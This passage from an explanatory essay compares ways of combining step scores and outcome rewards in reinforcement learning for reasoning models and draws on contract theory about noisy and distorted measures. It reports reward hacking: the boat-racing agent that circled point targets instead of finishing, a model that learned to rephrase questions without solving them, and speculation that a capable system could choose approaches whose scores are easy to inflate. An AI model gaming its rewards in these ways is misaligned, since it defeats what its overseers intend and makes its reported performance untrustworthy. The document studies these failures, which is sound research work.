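When the conditions do hold, shaping affects how the system learns but not what it should ultimately do. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates of each action's value. Good estimates can save a lot of trial and error. Standard GRPO doesn't get this benefit because it compares the totals of whole solutions, and subtracting 0.60 from every total leaves the advantages unchanged.

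### Rewards for progress

Klassen notes that the best reward still obtainable from each situation would make an ideal potential, which suggests using the chance of eventual success. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, based step scores on this idea, but measured the chance with a second policy, called the prover. A step's progress is the prover's chance of reaching the right answer after the step minus its chance before. Training then credits the step with:

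the system's own chance of success after the step + α × the prover's progress

The constant α sets the weight on progress. If training added up the prover's progress over a whole solution, the intermediate terms would cancel, leaving only the outcome minus the prover's initial chance of success. Setlur and colleagues prevent this by crediting each step with only its own progress. The method therefore does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same, but it can reinforce a useful step in a failed solution.

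The prover has to differ from the system. If they are the same, the progress term pushes training in the same direction as the outcome reward and changes only the size of the update. A very weak prover fails no matter which step it continues from, so no step changes its chance of success. A very strong one succeeds from any step, even one that merely restates the question. When the researchers rewarded steps by a strong prover's chance of success, instead of by how much each step changed that chance, the system learned to rephrase the question without ever solving it.

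One way to get a prover of suitable strength is to let the system make K attempts and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

| System's chance before and after a step | Progress with K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, then 10% | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 50%, then 70% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

More attempts enlarge the differences between steps when the system usually fails, but erase them when it often succeeds. Similarly, a theorem in the paper guarantees an improvement that grows with how sharply the prover distinguishes the system's possible steps, and shrinks if the prover and the system rank those steps in opposite ways. A prover can therefore be useful even if it is weaker than the system.

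The experiments support this. Setlur and colleagues trained Google's 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models on the MATH problems. They used a separate model to predict the prover's progress, so they didn't have to finish every partial solution during training. Accuracy was more than 7 points higher than with outcome rewards alone, and the smaller model needed about a sixth as many samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, although both soon became stronger than it. Nobody has a reliable way to pick the prover in advance or update it as the model improves, which the researchers list as an open problem.

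Later results have been less encouraging. Singh, Chen and colleagues found no benefit from progress scores over many training runs. The amount of text the system generated suggests that it finished its own partial solutions in those runs. If so, it was acting as its own prover, and the theory would predict no gain. But in a survey covering a wider range of step scores, Liu and colleagues also report that outcome rewards sometimes do better in reinforcement learning.

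Progress rewards don't depend on whether the reasoning is sound, so an error that leads back to the correct answer still earns a reward. If the prover's chances of success match the potentials in the pens example, B loses 0.55 for its first mistake and gains 0.90 for its second.

### Centering the scores of wrong answers

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) lets step scores count for both right and wrong answers. Its method, PROGRS, adds a weighted step score to the usual outcome advantage. Right answers keep their step scores unchanged. For each wrong answer, PROGRS first subtracts the average step score of all the wrong answers in the group, so that wrong answers gain nothing as a group.

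In one example, the system has to find the largest value of a fraction involving four positive numbers. It assumes without justification that all four are equal and answers 3/4, but the maximum is about 0.81. The working is otherwise orderly and gets a step score of 0.736. Centering subtracts the average score of the wrong answers to this problem, 0.643, which leaves a bonus of only 0.093 before weighting. The solution still ranks above less coherent wrong answers.

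Centering also works when every attempt fails, because the better-scored failures are still above the average. PROGRS doesn't divide the centered scores by their standard deviation, so a small weight still has a small effect, as it does with Dr. GRPO.

Centering is useful because it shifts the average training update toward right answers. Giving the same positive bonus to every wrong solution makes wrong answers more likely overall, and centering removes that bonus. The paper is therefore mistaken that centering leaves the average update unchanged and only makes it less noisy.

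PROGRS trained a 1.5-billion-parameter math model using a PRM's step scores and a penalty for solutions whose scores jump up and down between neighboring steps. With eight attempts per problem, it reached 74.9% on MATH-500, while outcome-only training reached 68.4% with eight attempts and 69.7% with 16. Accuracy fell to 67.8% without centering the step scores and to 71.8% without the penalty. The uncentered version still did slightly better than outcome-only training on average across all six tests, so raw step scores weren't harmful everywhere.

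Rezaei Ravari and colleagues also compared PROGRS with four other ways of using the PRM, each with four attempts per problem. PROGRS scored 74.1% on MATH-500, and the best alternative scored 65.7%. By the paper's own figures, PROGRS won on four of the six tests, not on all six as stated in the text. The alternative that subtracts the average of the whole group, including right answers, did better on the 2024 AIME and marginally better on AMC, another high-school competition.

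Results for a 7-billion-parameter model were also mixed. PROGRS led on three tests, including MATH-500, but an outcome-only system scored 66.0% on AMC, compared with 57.0% for PROGRS. The comparisons count only the number of attempts and answer length, not the considerable computation needed to run the PRM during training.

### How the rules compare

These methods can't be ranked by their reported gains, because the researchers used different models, judges and baselines. The formulas do allow a direct comparison of what each rule rewards. In the table, "lucky reasoning" means faulty steps that happen to end in a right answer, as in Solution B.

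| Rule | Can a wrong answer outrank a right one? | Is there a signal when every attempt fails? | Does sound reasoning earn more than lucky reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gate | No | No | Yes |
| PAPO | Only in groups of nine or more | No | Yes |
| VeriGate | No | Yes | No |
| Potential-based shaping | No | Only if training credits steps without waiting for the full total | No |
| Progress rewards | Steps in a wrong solution can earn more than steps in a right one | Yes, if the prover's chance of success changes | No |
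| PROGRS | Not if the weight on step scores is below 2 | Yes | Yes |

PROGRS does best on these three points if the PRM ranks solutions sensibly. When every attempt at a problem fails, PROGRS makes the higher-scored failures more likely, with no correct attempt to check the PRM's ranking against. A simple gate avoids this risk, so it is safer when the system already solves most of its training problems at least occasionally.

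Potential-based shaping is safe because it doesn't change which policy is best, but for the same reason it can't favor sound reasoning. If two policies, A and B, are equally good before shaping, they are equally good afterward, whatever potential the designer chooses. A developer who wants the system to prefer A has to change which policy is best, and must then rely on the judge's opinion even on problems where every answer is right.

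## What contract theory says about weighting noisy measures

Since the 1970s, economists working on contract theory have studied how much an employee's pay should depend on results and how much on observed work. They have an exact answer for measures that are right on average but noisy, meaning luck or error pushes them up or down. Measures that consistently reward the wrong thing need separate treatment.

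### Hidden effort and risky pay

The principal is the party who delegates a task, and the agent is the party who does it. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) describes the usual order of events. The principal offers a contract, which the agent can accept or refuse. An agent who accepts then takes an action that the principal can't see and that costs the agent something. The result depends on both the action and luck. The principal gets the benefit and pays the agent whatever the contract promised for that result.

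*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) treats the agent's action as effort. The agent's welfare is the utility of their pay minus the disutility of their effort. The agent is risk-averse, so they would rather have £100 for certain than an even chance of £200 or nothing. The principal looks for the most profitable contract under two constraints. The agent accepts a contract only if they expect to do at least as well as they could elsewhere, and once they accept, they choose the level of effort that is best for them under that contract.

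Paying an agent based on results gives them a reason to work, but it also makes their pay depend partly on luck. If the agent is risk-averse and free to decline, the principal must offer higher average pay to compensate for that risk.

This trade-off disappears if luck plays no part, because the result then reveals the effort. It also disappears if the agent doesn't mind risk. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), explains that the principal can then charge the agent a fixed fee and let them keep whatever the project earns.

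In the remaining cases, how should pay vary with the result? Suppose the agent can choose only high or low effort, and the principal wants high effort. The best contract satisfies

1 ÷ (marginal utility of pay at result *x*) = *m* + *k* × [1 − *f*_low(*x*) ÷ *f*_high(*x*)]

where *f*_low(*x*) and *f*_high(*x*) are the probabilities of result *x* under low and high effort, and *m* and *k* are positive constants. An extra pound matters less to a risk-averse agent who already has more, so the left side rises with pay. A result twice as likely under high effort makes the bracket 1/2, and a result twice as likely under low effort makes it −1. Pay therefore depends on how strongly the result points to high effort.

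The principal acts like a statistician inferring what the agent did. Holmström found this surprising because the principal in the model already knows what effort the contract will lead the agent to choose. Since pay depends on this inference, a better result doesn't always earn more. An excellent result might suggest that the agent coasted in good times, while a middling one might suggest hard work in bad times.

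### The informativeness principle

Suppose the principal sees a second signal, *y*, as well as the result. Holmström calls the signal valuable if some contract that uses both *x* and *y* makes the principal and the agent strictly better off than the best contract that uses *x* alone. The signal is uninformative if, for every level of effort *a*, the joint probability of *x* and *y* splits into two factors:

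*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x*, *a*)

Effort appears only in *h*, which doesn't contain *y*, so anyone who knows *x* learns nothing more about effort from *y*. The informativeness principle is that a signal is valuable exactly when it is informative. Steven Shavell independently proved half of this, that informative signals are valuable.

The proof assumes that:

- the agent is risk-averse, and the utility of pay and the cost of effort are separate terms
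- both parties agree on the probabilities, and the agent chooses effort before learning anything about luck
- effort changes how likely each result is, but not which results are possible
- under the best contract based on *x* alone, the agent has a single best level of effort, which isn't at the edge of the possible range
- the signal is free, and the principal can write any contract they like

One of Holmström's examples is a repairman whose effort determines how long one part of a machine lasts. The machine also has another part that the repairman can't affect. If the machine stops after a given time, the repairman should earn more when the other part failed, because their own part was still working and might have lasted much longer. Which part failed is evidence about the repairman's effort, even though the breakdown costs the principal the same either way.

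Insurance gives an example of an uninformative signal. If a homeowner's precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not how much the burglars take, then once a break-in has happened, the insurer learns nothing more about the precautions from the size of the loss. A risk-neutral insurer should then charge a fixed deductible for any break-in and cover the rest of the loss.

A very small weight on a noisy signal improves incentives in proportion to the weight, while the variance it adds grows only with the weight's square. Some small weight is therefore always worthwhile, however noisy the signal, and Holmström concludes that even casual supervision can benefit both sides. The gain may still be too small to justify the cost of collecting the signal. Holmström suggests saving money by investigating only after a bad result. VeriGate similarly uses step scores only when every attempt fails.

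*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* reports that economists regard the principle as the most robust finding in the field, and that researchers have judged executives' pay by whether it leaves out informative signals. But the principle depends on the freedom to write any contract. Suppose a signal reveals only that luck played an unusually large part in the result. The best contract would then make pay depend less on the result. A weighted sum can't do that, because it can only add or subtract something for the signal itself, which creates risk without improving incentives.

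### Weights proportional to precision

Much of the theory uses linear contracts, which add a fixed salary to a weighted sum of the measures, partly because they are hard to game. A salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target may push sales into the next month once the target is safe or out of reach. With a constant commission, every sale earns the same commission rate whenever it happens. Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1987 that a linear contract is optimal in a model where the agent can adjust their effort continually as results come in.

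Suppose effort *a* costs the agent *a*²/2 and is worth *a* to the principal. The outcome measure equals *a* plus noise with variance 4, the process measure equals *a* plus noise with variance 1, and the two noises are independent. The weights on these measures are *w*ₒ and *w*ₚ. The agent's risk aversion is 1, which in this model means that each unit of variance in pay is as bad for them as losing half a unit of pay.

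**Effort.** An extra unit of effort raises average pay by *w*ₒ + *w*ₚ and costs the agent *a*. The agent therefore works until *a* = *w*ₒ + *w*ₚ, so effort depends only on the total weight.

The variance of pay is 4*w*ₒ² + *w*ₚ². For a given total weight, this is smallest when moving a little weight from one measure to the other makes no difference, which happens when 8*w*ₒ = 2*w*ₚ. The process measure should therefore get four times the weight of the outcome measure. The weights are proportional to precision (1 divided by the variance), which is 1/4 for the outcome measure and 1 for the process measure.

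**The total.** If the total weight is *W*, the outcome measure gets *W*/5 and the process measure gets 4*W*/5, and the variance of pay is 0.8*W*². The fixed salary only divides the gains between the two parties, so the best contract maximizes their combined value:

*W* − *W*²/2 − 0.4*W*²

This is largest when 1 − *W* − 0.8*W* = 0, so *W* = 1/(1 + 0.8) = 0.556. Of this total, 0.111 goes to the outcome measure and 0.444 to the process measure.

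The table below repeats the calculation for process measures of different quality. The outcome measure's variance stays at 4, and λ is the process measure's share of the total weight.

| Variance of process measure | Weight on outcome | Weight on process | λ | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No process measure | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 16 | 0.190 | 0.048 | 0.20 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.50 | 0.167 |
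| 1 | 0.111 | 0.444 | 0.80 | 0.278 |
| 0.25 | 0.048 | 0.762 | 0.94 | 0.405 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |

A better process measure justifies stronger rewards overall, but the weight on the outcome still falls. The outcome measure also adds little once a good process measure is available. With a process variance of 1, the combined value is 0.25 with the process measure alone and 0.278 with both measures.

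Risk aversion affects the total weight but not how it is split between the two measures. If risk aversion were 4 instead of 1, the total weight would fall to 0.238, and four fifths of it would still go to the process measure. If risk aversion were zero, the total would be 1 and any split would work equally well.

The simple rule depends on the two noises being independent. Suppose the outcome measure repeats the process measure's error and adds its own noise with a variance of 3, perhaps because both come from the same records. Each measure has the same variance as before, but the outcome measure now adds no information to the process measure. Under the informativeness principle, the outcome measure therefore gets no weight, and the process measure gets a weight of 0.5.

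### Why a result can deserve no weight

In the last row of the table, the principal observes the work perfectly and the outcome's weight is zero, even though the outcome is all the principal wants. Once the principal knows the effort, the rest of the outcome is luck. Making pay depend on luck would expose the agent to risk without changing how hard they work. In Holmström's farming example, if a natural disaster destroys the crop, the farm workers' pay shouldn't suffer beyond whatever share of the risk they would have agreed to anyway.

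The size of the reward still depends on how much the principal values effort. If each unit of effort were worth twice as much, both weights in the example would double. But their ratio would stay at four to one, because it depends only on how informative the measures are about effort.

This conclusion holds only if the principal observes everything the agent contributes. A supervisor who sees how many hours someone works but not how carefully can still learn something from the result. The model also assumes that the principal knows how effort affects the chances of each result, but many managers don't know this.

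### Watching the work or measuring the results

Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, made this knowledge one of two conditions for deciding how to manage people. Managers can control behavior if they understand how the work produces results, and they can control outcomes if they can measure the results. Ouchi gave an example of each combination:

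| | Managers understand the work | Managers don't understand the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Results are easy to measure** | Either method (the Apollo Moon program) | Measure results (a fashion boutique) |
| **Results are hard to measure** | Watch the work (a tin-can plant) | Neither method (a corporate research laboratory) |

If every machine and worker in the tin-can plant follows the right steps, the cans will be good, so nobody has to inspect them. Nobody can write down rules for choosing fashionable dresses, but a boutique can easily track a buyer's sales, profit margins and markdowns. Apollo's engineers could both specify every step and tell whether a capsule had returned. They had hundreds of controllers monitor the steps because a single failure would have done too much harm.

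The research laboratory has no rules for making discoveries, and people may need 50 years to appreciate one. Ouchi says that such organizations choose their members carefully and rely on professional training and shared values. In the linear model, both measures are so noisy that both weights should be close to zero, which leaves the researchers on a fixed salary.

*Control* (Eisenhardt, 1985) combined Ouchi's conditions with the economists' point about risk and tested the combined theory on 54 specialty shops in a shopping center near San Francisco. In 33 shops, salespeople earned a salary or hourly wage, which Eisenhardt counted as paying for behavior. In the other 21, at least 30% of their pay came from commission. Eisenhardt predicted that shops would be more likely to pay a salary when selling was routine, when managers could easily watch their staff, when commissions were expensive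 to administer, and when business was uncertain.

All four factors were related to pay in the predicted direction. Together they accounted for about half of the variation in how shops paid, and a model using them correctly classified 45 of the 54 shops (83%). Guessing "salary" for every shop would have been right 61% of the time. Since Eisenhardt fitted the model to the same shops, it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

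How routine the selling was mattered by far the most. How uncertain the business was mattered the least, and that result was significant only at the 10% level. Eisenhardt judged how routine the work was partly by how much help customers received, which allows another explanation. Where customers need help, a salesperson's effort has more influence on sales, so sales are a better measure of effort. Commissions then make sense even if the manager can see everything the salesperson does.

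The shops also seemed to treat commissions and supervision as substitutes. Shops where commissions were expensive to run tended to supervise their staff more closely, as the precision rule would suggest. But Eisenhardt inferred the cost of commissions partly from the size of the chain, and the ease of supervision from the size of the shop and its staff. If small chains tend to have small shops, that could explain the pattern.

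Other studies support the importance of information. Holmström cites research by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein, which found that electronics firms were more likely to sell through employees on fixed wages than through independent representatives on commission when individual performance was hard to evaluate. *The Management of Complex Tasks in Organizations* extends Ouchi's approach to the development of information systems, which is far from routine work, and again proposes that knowledge of the task is a key influence on how managers control it. In *Organizational control and project performance*, a survey of Australian construction and information services companies supported eight of nine hypotheses from a model in which several kinds of control interact.

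The evidence on risk is weaker. Holmström notes in his lecture that firms often give stronger incentives where risk is higher, the opposite of what the formula for the total weight predicts. This may be because the formula is about measurement error, whereas much of the risk in business is about which action will succeed. A firm in a changing market may gain by giving employees strong incentives to respond to what they see.

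### Seeing a project halfway

Neither the shops nor the basic model separates a job into stages. *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (Zhang and Fang, 2026) adds one intermediate stage. The agent chooses a first action, which leads to an intermediate state with some probability, and then a final action, which leads to an outcome. The principal sees the state and the outcome but neither action, and benefits only from the outcome.

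The agent in this model doesn't mind risk, but the principal can't make payments negative. The principal therefore can't charge the agent a fixed fee for the project, so the difficulty is now how to motivate the agent without overpaying. The principal can use the intermediate state in two ways. A pay-halfway contract adds a payment if the project reaches certain states, and a terminate-halfway contract ends the project if it reaches certain other states.

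In one of their examples, a teacher gains 5 if a student's program works. Preparing for a mid-term presentation costs the student 1.8 and gives them a 90% chance of passing it. Without preparation, they always fail. If the student passes, the program always works without further effort. If they fail, it works 10% of the time, or 80% with further effort costing 2.

The best contract that pays only for a working program offers 2.22 and leaves the teacher with an average of 2.53. Paying 2 for passing the presentation and 0.1 for a working program leaves the teacher with 2.66. Dropping the 0.1 would raise this to 2.75 if the student prepares when preparing and not preparing are equally attractive, as the paper's model assumes. The teacher does best by paying nothing for the working program because only a student who prepared can pass the presentation.

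The main results depend on what the intermediate state reveals:

| What the state reveals | Does paying halfway help? | Does terminating halfway help? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the final outcome | No | No |
| How promising the project is, but not what the agent did | No | It can |
| Both how promising the project is and what the agent did | It can | It can |

Paying for an intermediate state is therefore useful because the state provides information about the agent's first action, much as the informativeness principle would suggest. Termination can also let the employer act on information about the project's prospects. In another example, ending a worker's job after a bad interim evaluation raises the employer's profit from 1.2 to 1.8. But termination isn't always better, because it also ends projects that started badly but that the agent could still have rescued at a profit.

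The "No" for paying halfway in the middle row depends on how Zhang and Fang define the contract. Their contract adds a payment for the state to a payment for the outcome, so success earns the same bonus from every state. If the bonus could depend on the state, the principal could offer it only in states where success still required effort. A weighted sum of step and outcome scores has the same limitation, because it can't make the value of a right answer depend on the steps before it.

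### What this would recommend for training

If a system in training resembled the agent in these models, sound reasoning would correspond to effort, and developers would weight each score by how precisely it measures that reasoning. A program that checks final answers is almost never wrong about the answer, but it is a noisy measure of reasoning. In the pens problem, it passes Solution B, which has two wrong steps, and fails Solution C, which has only one. Step scores are noisy mainly because the judge makes mistakes.

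A developer could have experts read a sample of solutions, estimate the variance of each score's errors, and set

λ = precision of step scores ÷ (precision of step scores + precision of outcome scores)

With variances of 1 and 4, λ is 0.8. C overtakes B once λ passes 0.75, so the precision rule can rank a wrong answer above a right one, which a gate would never do. The developer would also have to allow for shared errors, for example if the PRM had learned from the same answer key that produces the outcome score. λ would rise as the judge improved, and a developer with a perfect judge of reasoning would stop rewarding right answers.

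Under Ouchi's conditions, λ should give most of the weight to whichever is easier to judge, the outcome or the steps. That is the outcome for a chip layout and the reasoning for a policy recommendation. This assumes an agent who dislikes risk and effort, which may not describe a system in training.

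## What contract theory says about distorted measures and expert agents

Weighting measures by their precision makes sense only if each one is right on average, and many are wrong in a consistent direction. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points. The system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Counting the points more precisely wouldn't have helped, because points were the wrong thing to reward.

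Distortion is the mismatch between what a measure rewards and what the principal values. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare it to the gaps in employment contracts, which exist because nobody can write a contract that covers everything that might happen. They argue that misspecified rewards are just as routine and largely unavoidable, so designers need to know how to use measures they expect to be wrong.

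### Paying for the part that is easy to measure

School tests measure basic skills much better than curiosity or creative thinking. If teachers earn a bonus for test scores, they may spend less time on what the tests leave out. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used this example to introduce a theory of jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure.

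In their model, the best bonus depends on how much unmeasured work the measured work displaces. If the measure has no noise, the best bonus for a unit of measured work is

value of that unit − (value of a unit of unmeasured work × units displaced)

Suppose a unit of test preparation is worth 1, a unit of broader teaching is worth 2, and each extra unit of preparation displaces 0.3 units of broader teaching. The best bonus is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If preparation displaces 0.6 units, the best bonus is −0.2, so the school should penalize high scores even though it values basic skills. If a teacher could lower the scores without effort, they would do so to avoid the penalty, and the best bonus would then be zero. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, the bonus should be larger than 1.

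The formula assumes that teachers do some broader teaching without being paid extra for it. Holmström and Milgrom make a similar assumption in a result about a builder remodeling a house. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and the job is worthless without some care. The builder is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and finds an hour spent on speed as tiring as an hour spent on care.

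Any bonus for speed leads this builder to spend every hour on speed, and any penalty for it leads them to spend none. With a fixed wage, they don't mind how they divide their hours, so they follow the homeowner's wishes. A fixed wage is therefore best even if the builder doesn't mind risk and the homeowner can measure speed perfectly.

This extreme answer depends on the two kinds of work being perfect substitutes for the builder. More generally, the bonus for an easily measured task should be weaker when competing tasks are harder to measure. This fits the observation that deadline clauses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality, but surprisingly rare in home remodeling. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge another plausible explanation, which is that homeowners often change their plans, and a change would cancel the deadline anyway.

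They also suggest two alternatives to weakening the bonus. The principal can restrict the activities that compete for the agent's time, or give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another.

The theory gives developers reason to be wary of step scores that cover only part of good reasoning. In the experiment by Palandye and colleagues, rewarding only matched calculations produced more right answers than outcome training, but less valid reasoning. Outcome scores can also be incomplete. A program that passes its tests may still be unreadable or insecure, and a strong reward for passing them does not discourage this.

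### Using two wrong measures to correct each other

If a principal has two measures that are wrong in different ways, combining them can work better than weakening the reward. Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie (1994) modeled this. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) used a model with several tasks to describe any performance measure by its distortion and its risk.

Suppose an analyst divides their effort between research and presentation. Each unit of research is worth 2 to the principal, and each unit of presentation is worth 1. The outcome measure is a client's rating, which rises by 1 for each unit of either. The process measure is taken from a log of the research. It rises by 1 for each unit of research and doesn't change with presentation. The analyst is risk-neutral, and their effort costs them half of (research² + presentation²).

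The analyst increases each kind of effort until the next unit costs as much as it pays. If *w*ₒ is the weight on the rating and *w*ₚ is the weight on the log, then

research = *w*ₒ + *w*ₚ

presentation = *w*ₒ

A fixed salary again divides the gains, so the best weights maximize the value of the work minus the cost of the effort.

**Outcome alone.** The analyst does equal amounts of research and presentation. The combined value is 3*w*ₒ − *w*ₒ², which reaches its maximum of 2.25 at *w*ₒ = 1.5.

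With process feedback alone, the analyst puts no effort into presentation. The combined value is 2*w*ₚ − *w*ₚ²/2, which reaches its maximum of 2 at *w*ₚ = 2.

When the contract puts a weight of 1 on both measures, the analyst does 2 units of research and 1 of presentation. The combined value is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, the most any contract could achieve, because each task now pays exactly what it is worth.

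The log is the worse measure on its own, but it deserves half the weight because it corrects the rating's bias toward presentation.

Distortion can also be represented here by the angle θ between two arrows, one for what the principal values, (2, 1), and one for what a measure rewards. Used alone, the measure can achieve cos²θ of the maximum. The angle is about 18° for the rating and 27° for the log, which gives 90% and 80%. The length of a measure's arrow doesn't matter, because the principal can offset it by changing the weight.

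The best weights can change completely when the principal's values change, even if the measures stay the same:

| Value of research, presentation | Outcome alone | Process alone | Both | Best weights (outcome, process) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 2 | 2.25 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 2, −1 |

In the last row, the log gets a negative weight even though the principal values research and the log measures it perfectly. The client's rating needs a weight of 2 to get enough presentation from the agent. That weight also pays the agent 2 for each unit of research, which is worth only 1 to the principal, so the principal uses the negative weight on the log to deduct the excess.

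### Measuring something worthless

A measure can be useful even if it tracks only things the principal doesn't value. Suppose the analyst's second activity is now to flatter the client. Research is worth 1 to the principal and flattery is worth 0, so the principal's values are (1, 0). The client's rating rises equally with both, so the outcome measure is (1, 1). The process measure detects only flattery, so it is (0, 1).

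With the rating alone, the best weight is 0.5, and the analyst does half a unit of research and half a unit of flattery, for a combined value of 0.25. The flattery detector is useless on its own, since there is no reason to reward flattery. But with a weight of 1 on the rating and −1 on the detector, the analyst does one unit of research and no flattery, which doubles the combined value to 0.5, the maximum.

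A process weight λ between 0 and 1 cannot produce this contract, because it never gives either score a negative weight. Developers sometimes use negative weights under another name, such as a length penalty to correct the distortion caused by padding.

Two measures can remove all the distortion in these examples because there are only two activities. A system that writes programs or gives advice can vary its behavior in far more ways than a developer can measure, so some distortion will usually remain. The principal also has to know what each measure rewards. A principal who didn't realize that flattery raises the client's rating would have no reason to build the detector.

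### When the agent knows which work matters

The analyst's principal knew what research and presentation were worth, but Raith (2008), in *Specific knowledge and performance measurement*, studies an agent who knows more than the principal about the consequences of their own actions. Paying for observed work (inputs) exposes the agent to the least risk, but only output-based pay encourages the agent to use their knowledge efficiently, so it is generally best to use both.

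A small example shows how the balance shifts. A salesperson has two clients, and a unit of effort is worth 3 with one client and 1 with the other. Only the salesperson knows which is which. The manager can log the salesperson's effort perfectly, but sales also depend on luck. The cost of effort is the same as before, and a weight of *w*ₒ on sales exposes the salesperson to risk that is as bad for them as losing *w*ₒ².

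If the manager pays only for effort, the best rate is 2 per unit. The salesperson then has no reason to favor either client, and the combined value is 4. Paying for sales as well gives the salesperson a reason to concentrate on the better client. The table shows the best contract for different gaps in value between the clients, with their average value held at 2.

| Value of effort with each client | Weight on sales | Weight on logged effort | Combined value |
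|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 2 | 4.00 |
| 2.5 and 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 4.05 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.50 |
| 4 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 7.20 |

In the first row, the salesperson knows nothing useful that the manager doesn't, and the manager sees the effort perfectly, so the outcome should get no weight. In the later rows, the manager still sees all the effort but can't tell whether it went to the right client, so the outcome should get more weight as the salesperson's private knowledge becomes more important.

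The same would apply to a system that became better than its overseers at predicting which steps would work. Even a judge who could identify every careless step wouldn't know which of two careful approaches was more promising, whereas outcome feedback would reward the better one. But this requires a sound outcome measure. A salesperson who knows their clients well may also know which ones they could mislead, and a commission on sales would encourage them to use that knowledge too.

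### Canada and Armenia

The basic model predicts weaker incentives where risk is higher, but incentives there are often stronger, which Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, uses private knowledge to explain. Three studies of sharecropping all found that farmers kept a larger share of their output where returns were more variable. Three of five studies of franchising found that it was more common where risk was higher, and the other two found no relationship. Among 11 studies of executives, three found weaker incentives where risk was higher, three found the opposite and five found neither.

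Prendergast imagines a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so head office makes most decisions there, monitors the manager's work and pays a salary with a small bonus. In Armenia, head office doesn't know what the manager should do. It leaves the decisions to the manager and ties the manager's pay to the project's profit, because it has no other good way to keep those decisions in line with its interests.

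In the formal model, the agent works on one of several tasks. The agent knows how productive each task is, while the firm knows only the range of possibilities. The agent also slightly prefers one task for personal reasons, and would pick it if the firm paid for effort and let them choose. The firm can either assign a task and pay for effort, or let the agent choose and pay for output. Output costs more to measure than effort.

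If two tasks look equally good to the firm, an expert who picks the better one raises productivity by 0.56 standard deviations on average. Suppose measuring output costs 1 more than measuring effort, and the agent's personal preference is negligible. Paying for output is then better if the standard deviation exceeds about 1.77. With three tasks, the threshold falls to about 1.18, because an expert's choice is more valuable when there are more options.

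This would favor outcome feedback on open-ended work, where a system has many possible approaches and its overseers can't tell which is best. But outcomes may be easier to fake in such work. Prendergast gives the example of surgeons rewarded for low death rates, who may avoid risky patients. Colleagues would probably notice this in routine appendectomies, but they might not in experimental surgery, which has fewer agreed standards.

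In one version of the model, the agent can inflate the measured output, for example by distorting the accounts. The best share of output to pay is then

*K* ÷ (*K* + *c*)

where *c* sets how costly real work is for the agent and *K* sets how costly inflating the measure is. If the two are equally costly, the agent should get half of the measured output. If inflating the measure costs a tenth as much as real work, the share falls to about 9%.

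Prendergast concludes that if measures become easier to corrupt as uncertainty rises, firms may do better to pay for output in predictable settings and for observed work in uncertain ones. The example behind this conclusion doesn't fully support it, because corruption in the example changes how hard the agent works but not which task scores best. The firm can therefore pay the agent a very small share of output, lose most of the agent's effort, and still benefit from the agent's choice of task. That benefit keeps growing with uncertainty, while the firm's loss from reduced effort is limited.

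A system that can look for approaches whose scores are easy to inflate is more worrying than the agent in this example. Its superior knowledge would help it choose the most misleading approach, so rewarding output would no longer reliably lead to the best choice. More private knowledge justifies putting more weight on outcomes only if the outcome check improves along with the system.

### When watching an expert makes them conform

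The informativeness principle implies that a principal never loses by seeing more of what the agent does. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, shows that the principal can lose when they can't commit to a contract based on what they see and the agent cares about appearing able. A fund manager who wants to keep their clients is in roughly this position. The clients benefit from seeing the consequences of the manager's decisions but can be worse off for seeing the decisions themselves.

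Suppose an expert has to predict a boom or a slump, which are equally likely. Half of all experts are able, but no expert knows whether they are. An able expert's private signal is always right before a boom but is a coin toss before a slump, and a weak expert's signal is always a coin toss. A boom signal therefore makes it more likely that the expert is able. Of the experts who get one, 60% are able, compared with a third of those who get a slump signal.

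If clients see only whether the prediction was right, experts look most able when they are right, so they follow their signals and are right 5/8 of the time.

Now suppose that clients see the prediction too, and expect experts to follow their signals. If a boom comes, clients give an expert who predicted it a 2/3 chance of being able, and one who predicted a slump no chance, because an able expert would have seen the boom coming. If a slump comes, clients learn nothing about ability from either prediction. An expert with a signal of a slump therefore does better by predicting a boom. So experts stop following their signals and all end up making the same prediction. They are right only half the time, and clients can no longer tell who is able.

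This happens only when one signal is much better evidence of ability than the other. If able experts also recognized at least three-quarters of slumps, they could follow their signals even when watched, and clients would benefit from seeing their predictions.

The fear of being visibly wrong also discourages conformity. Prat finds that the more likely the principal is to see the consequences, the safer it is for them to see the actions too. But *Costly transparency* (2012) finds that when principals already have strong expectations about the state of the world, it is never best for them to see both the action and its consequences.

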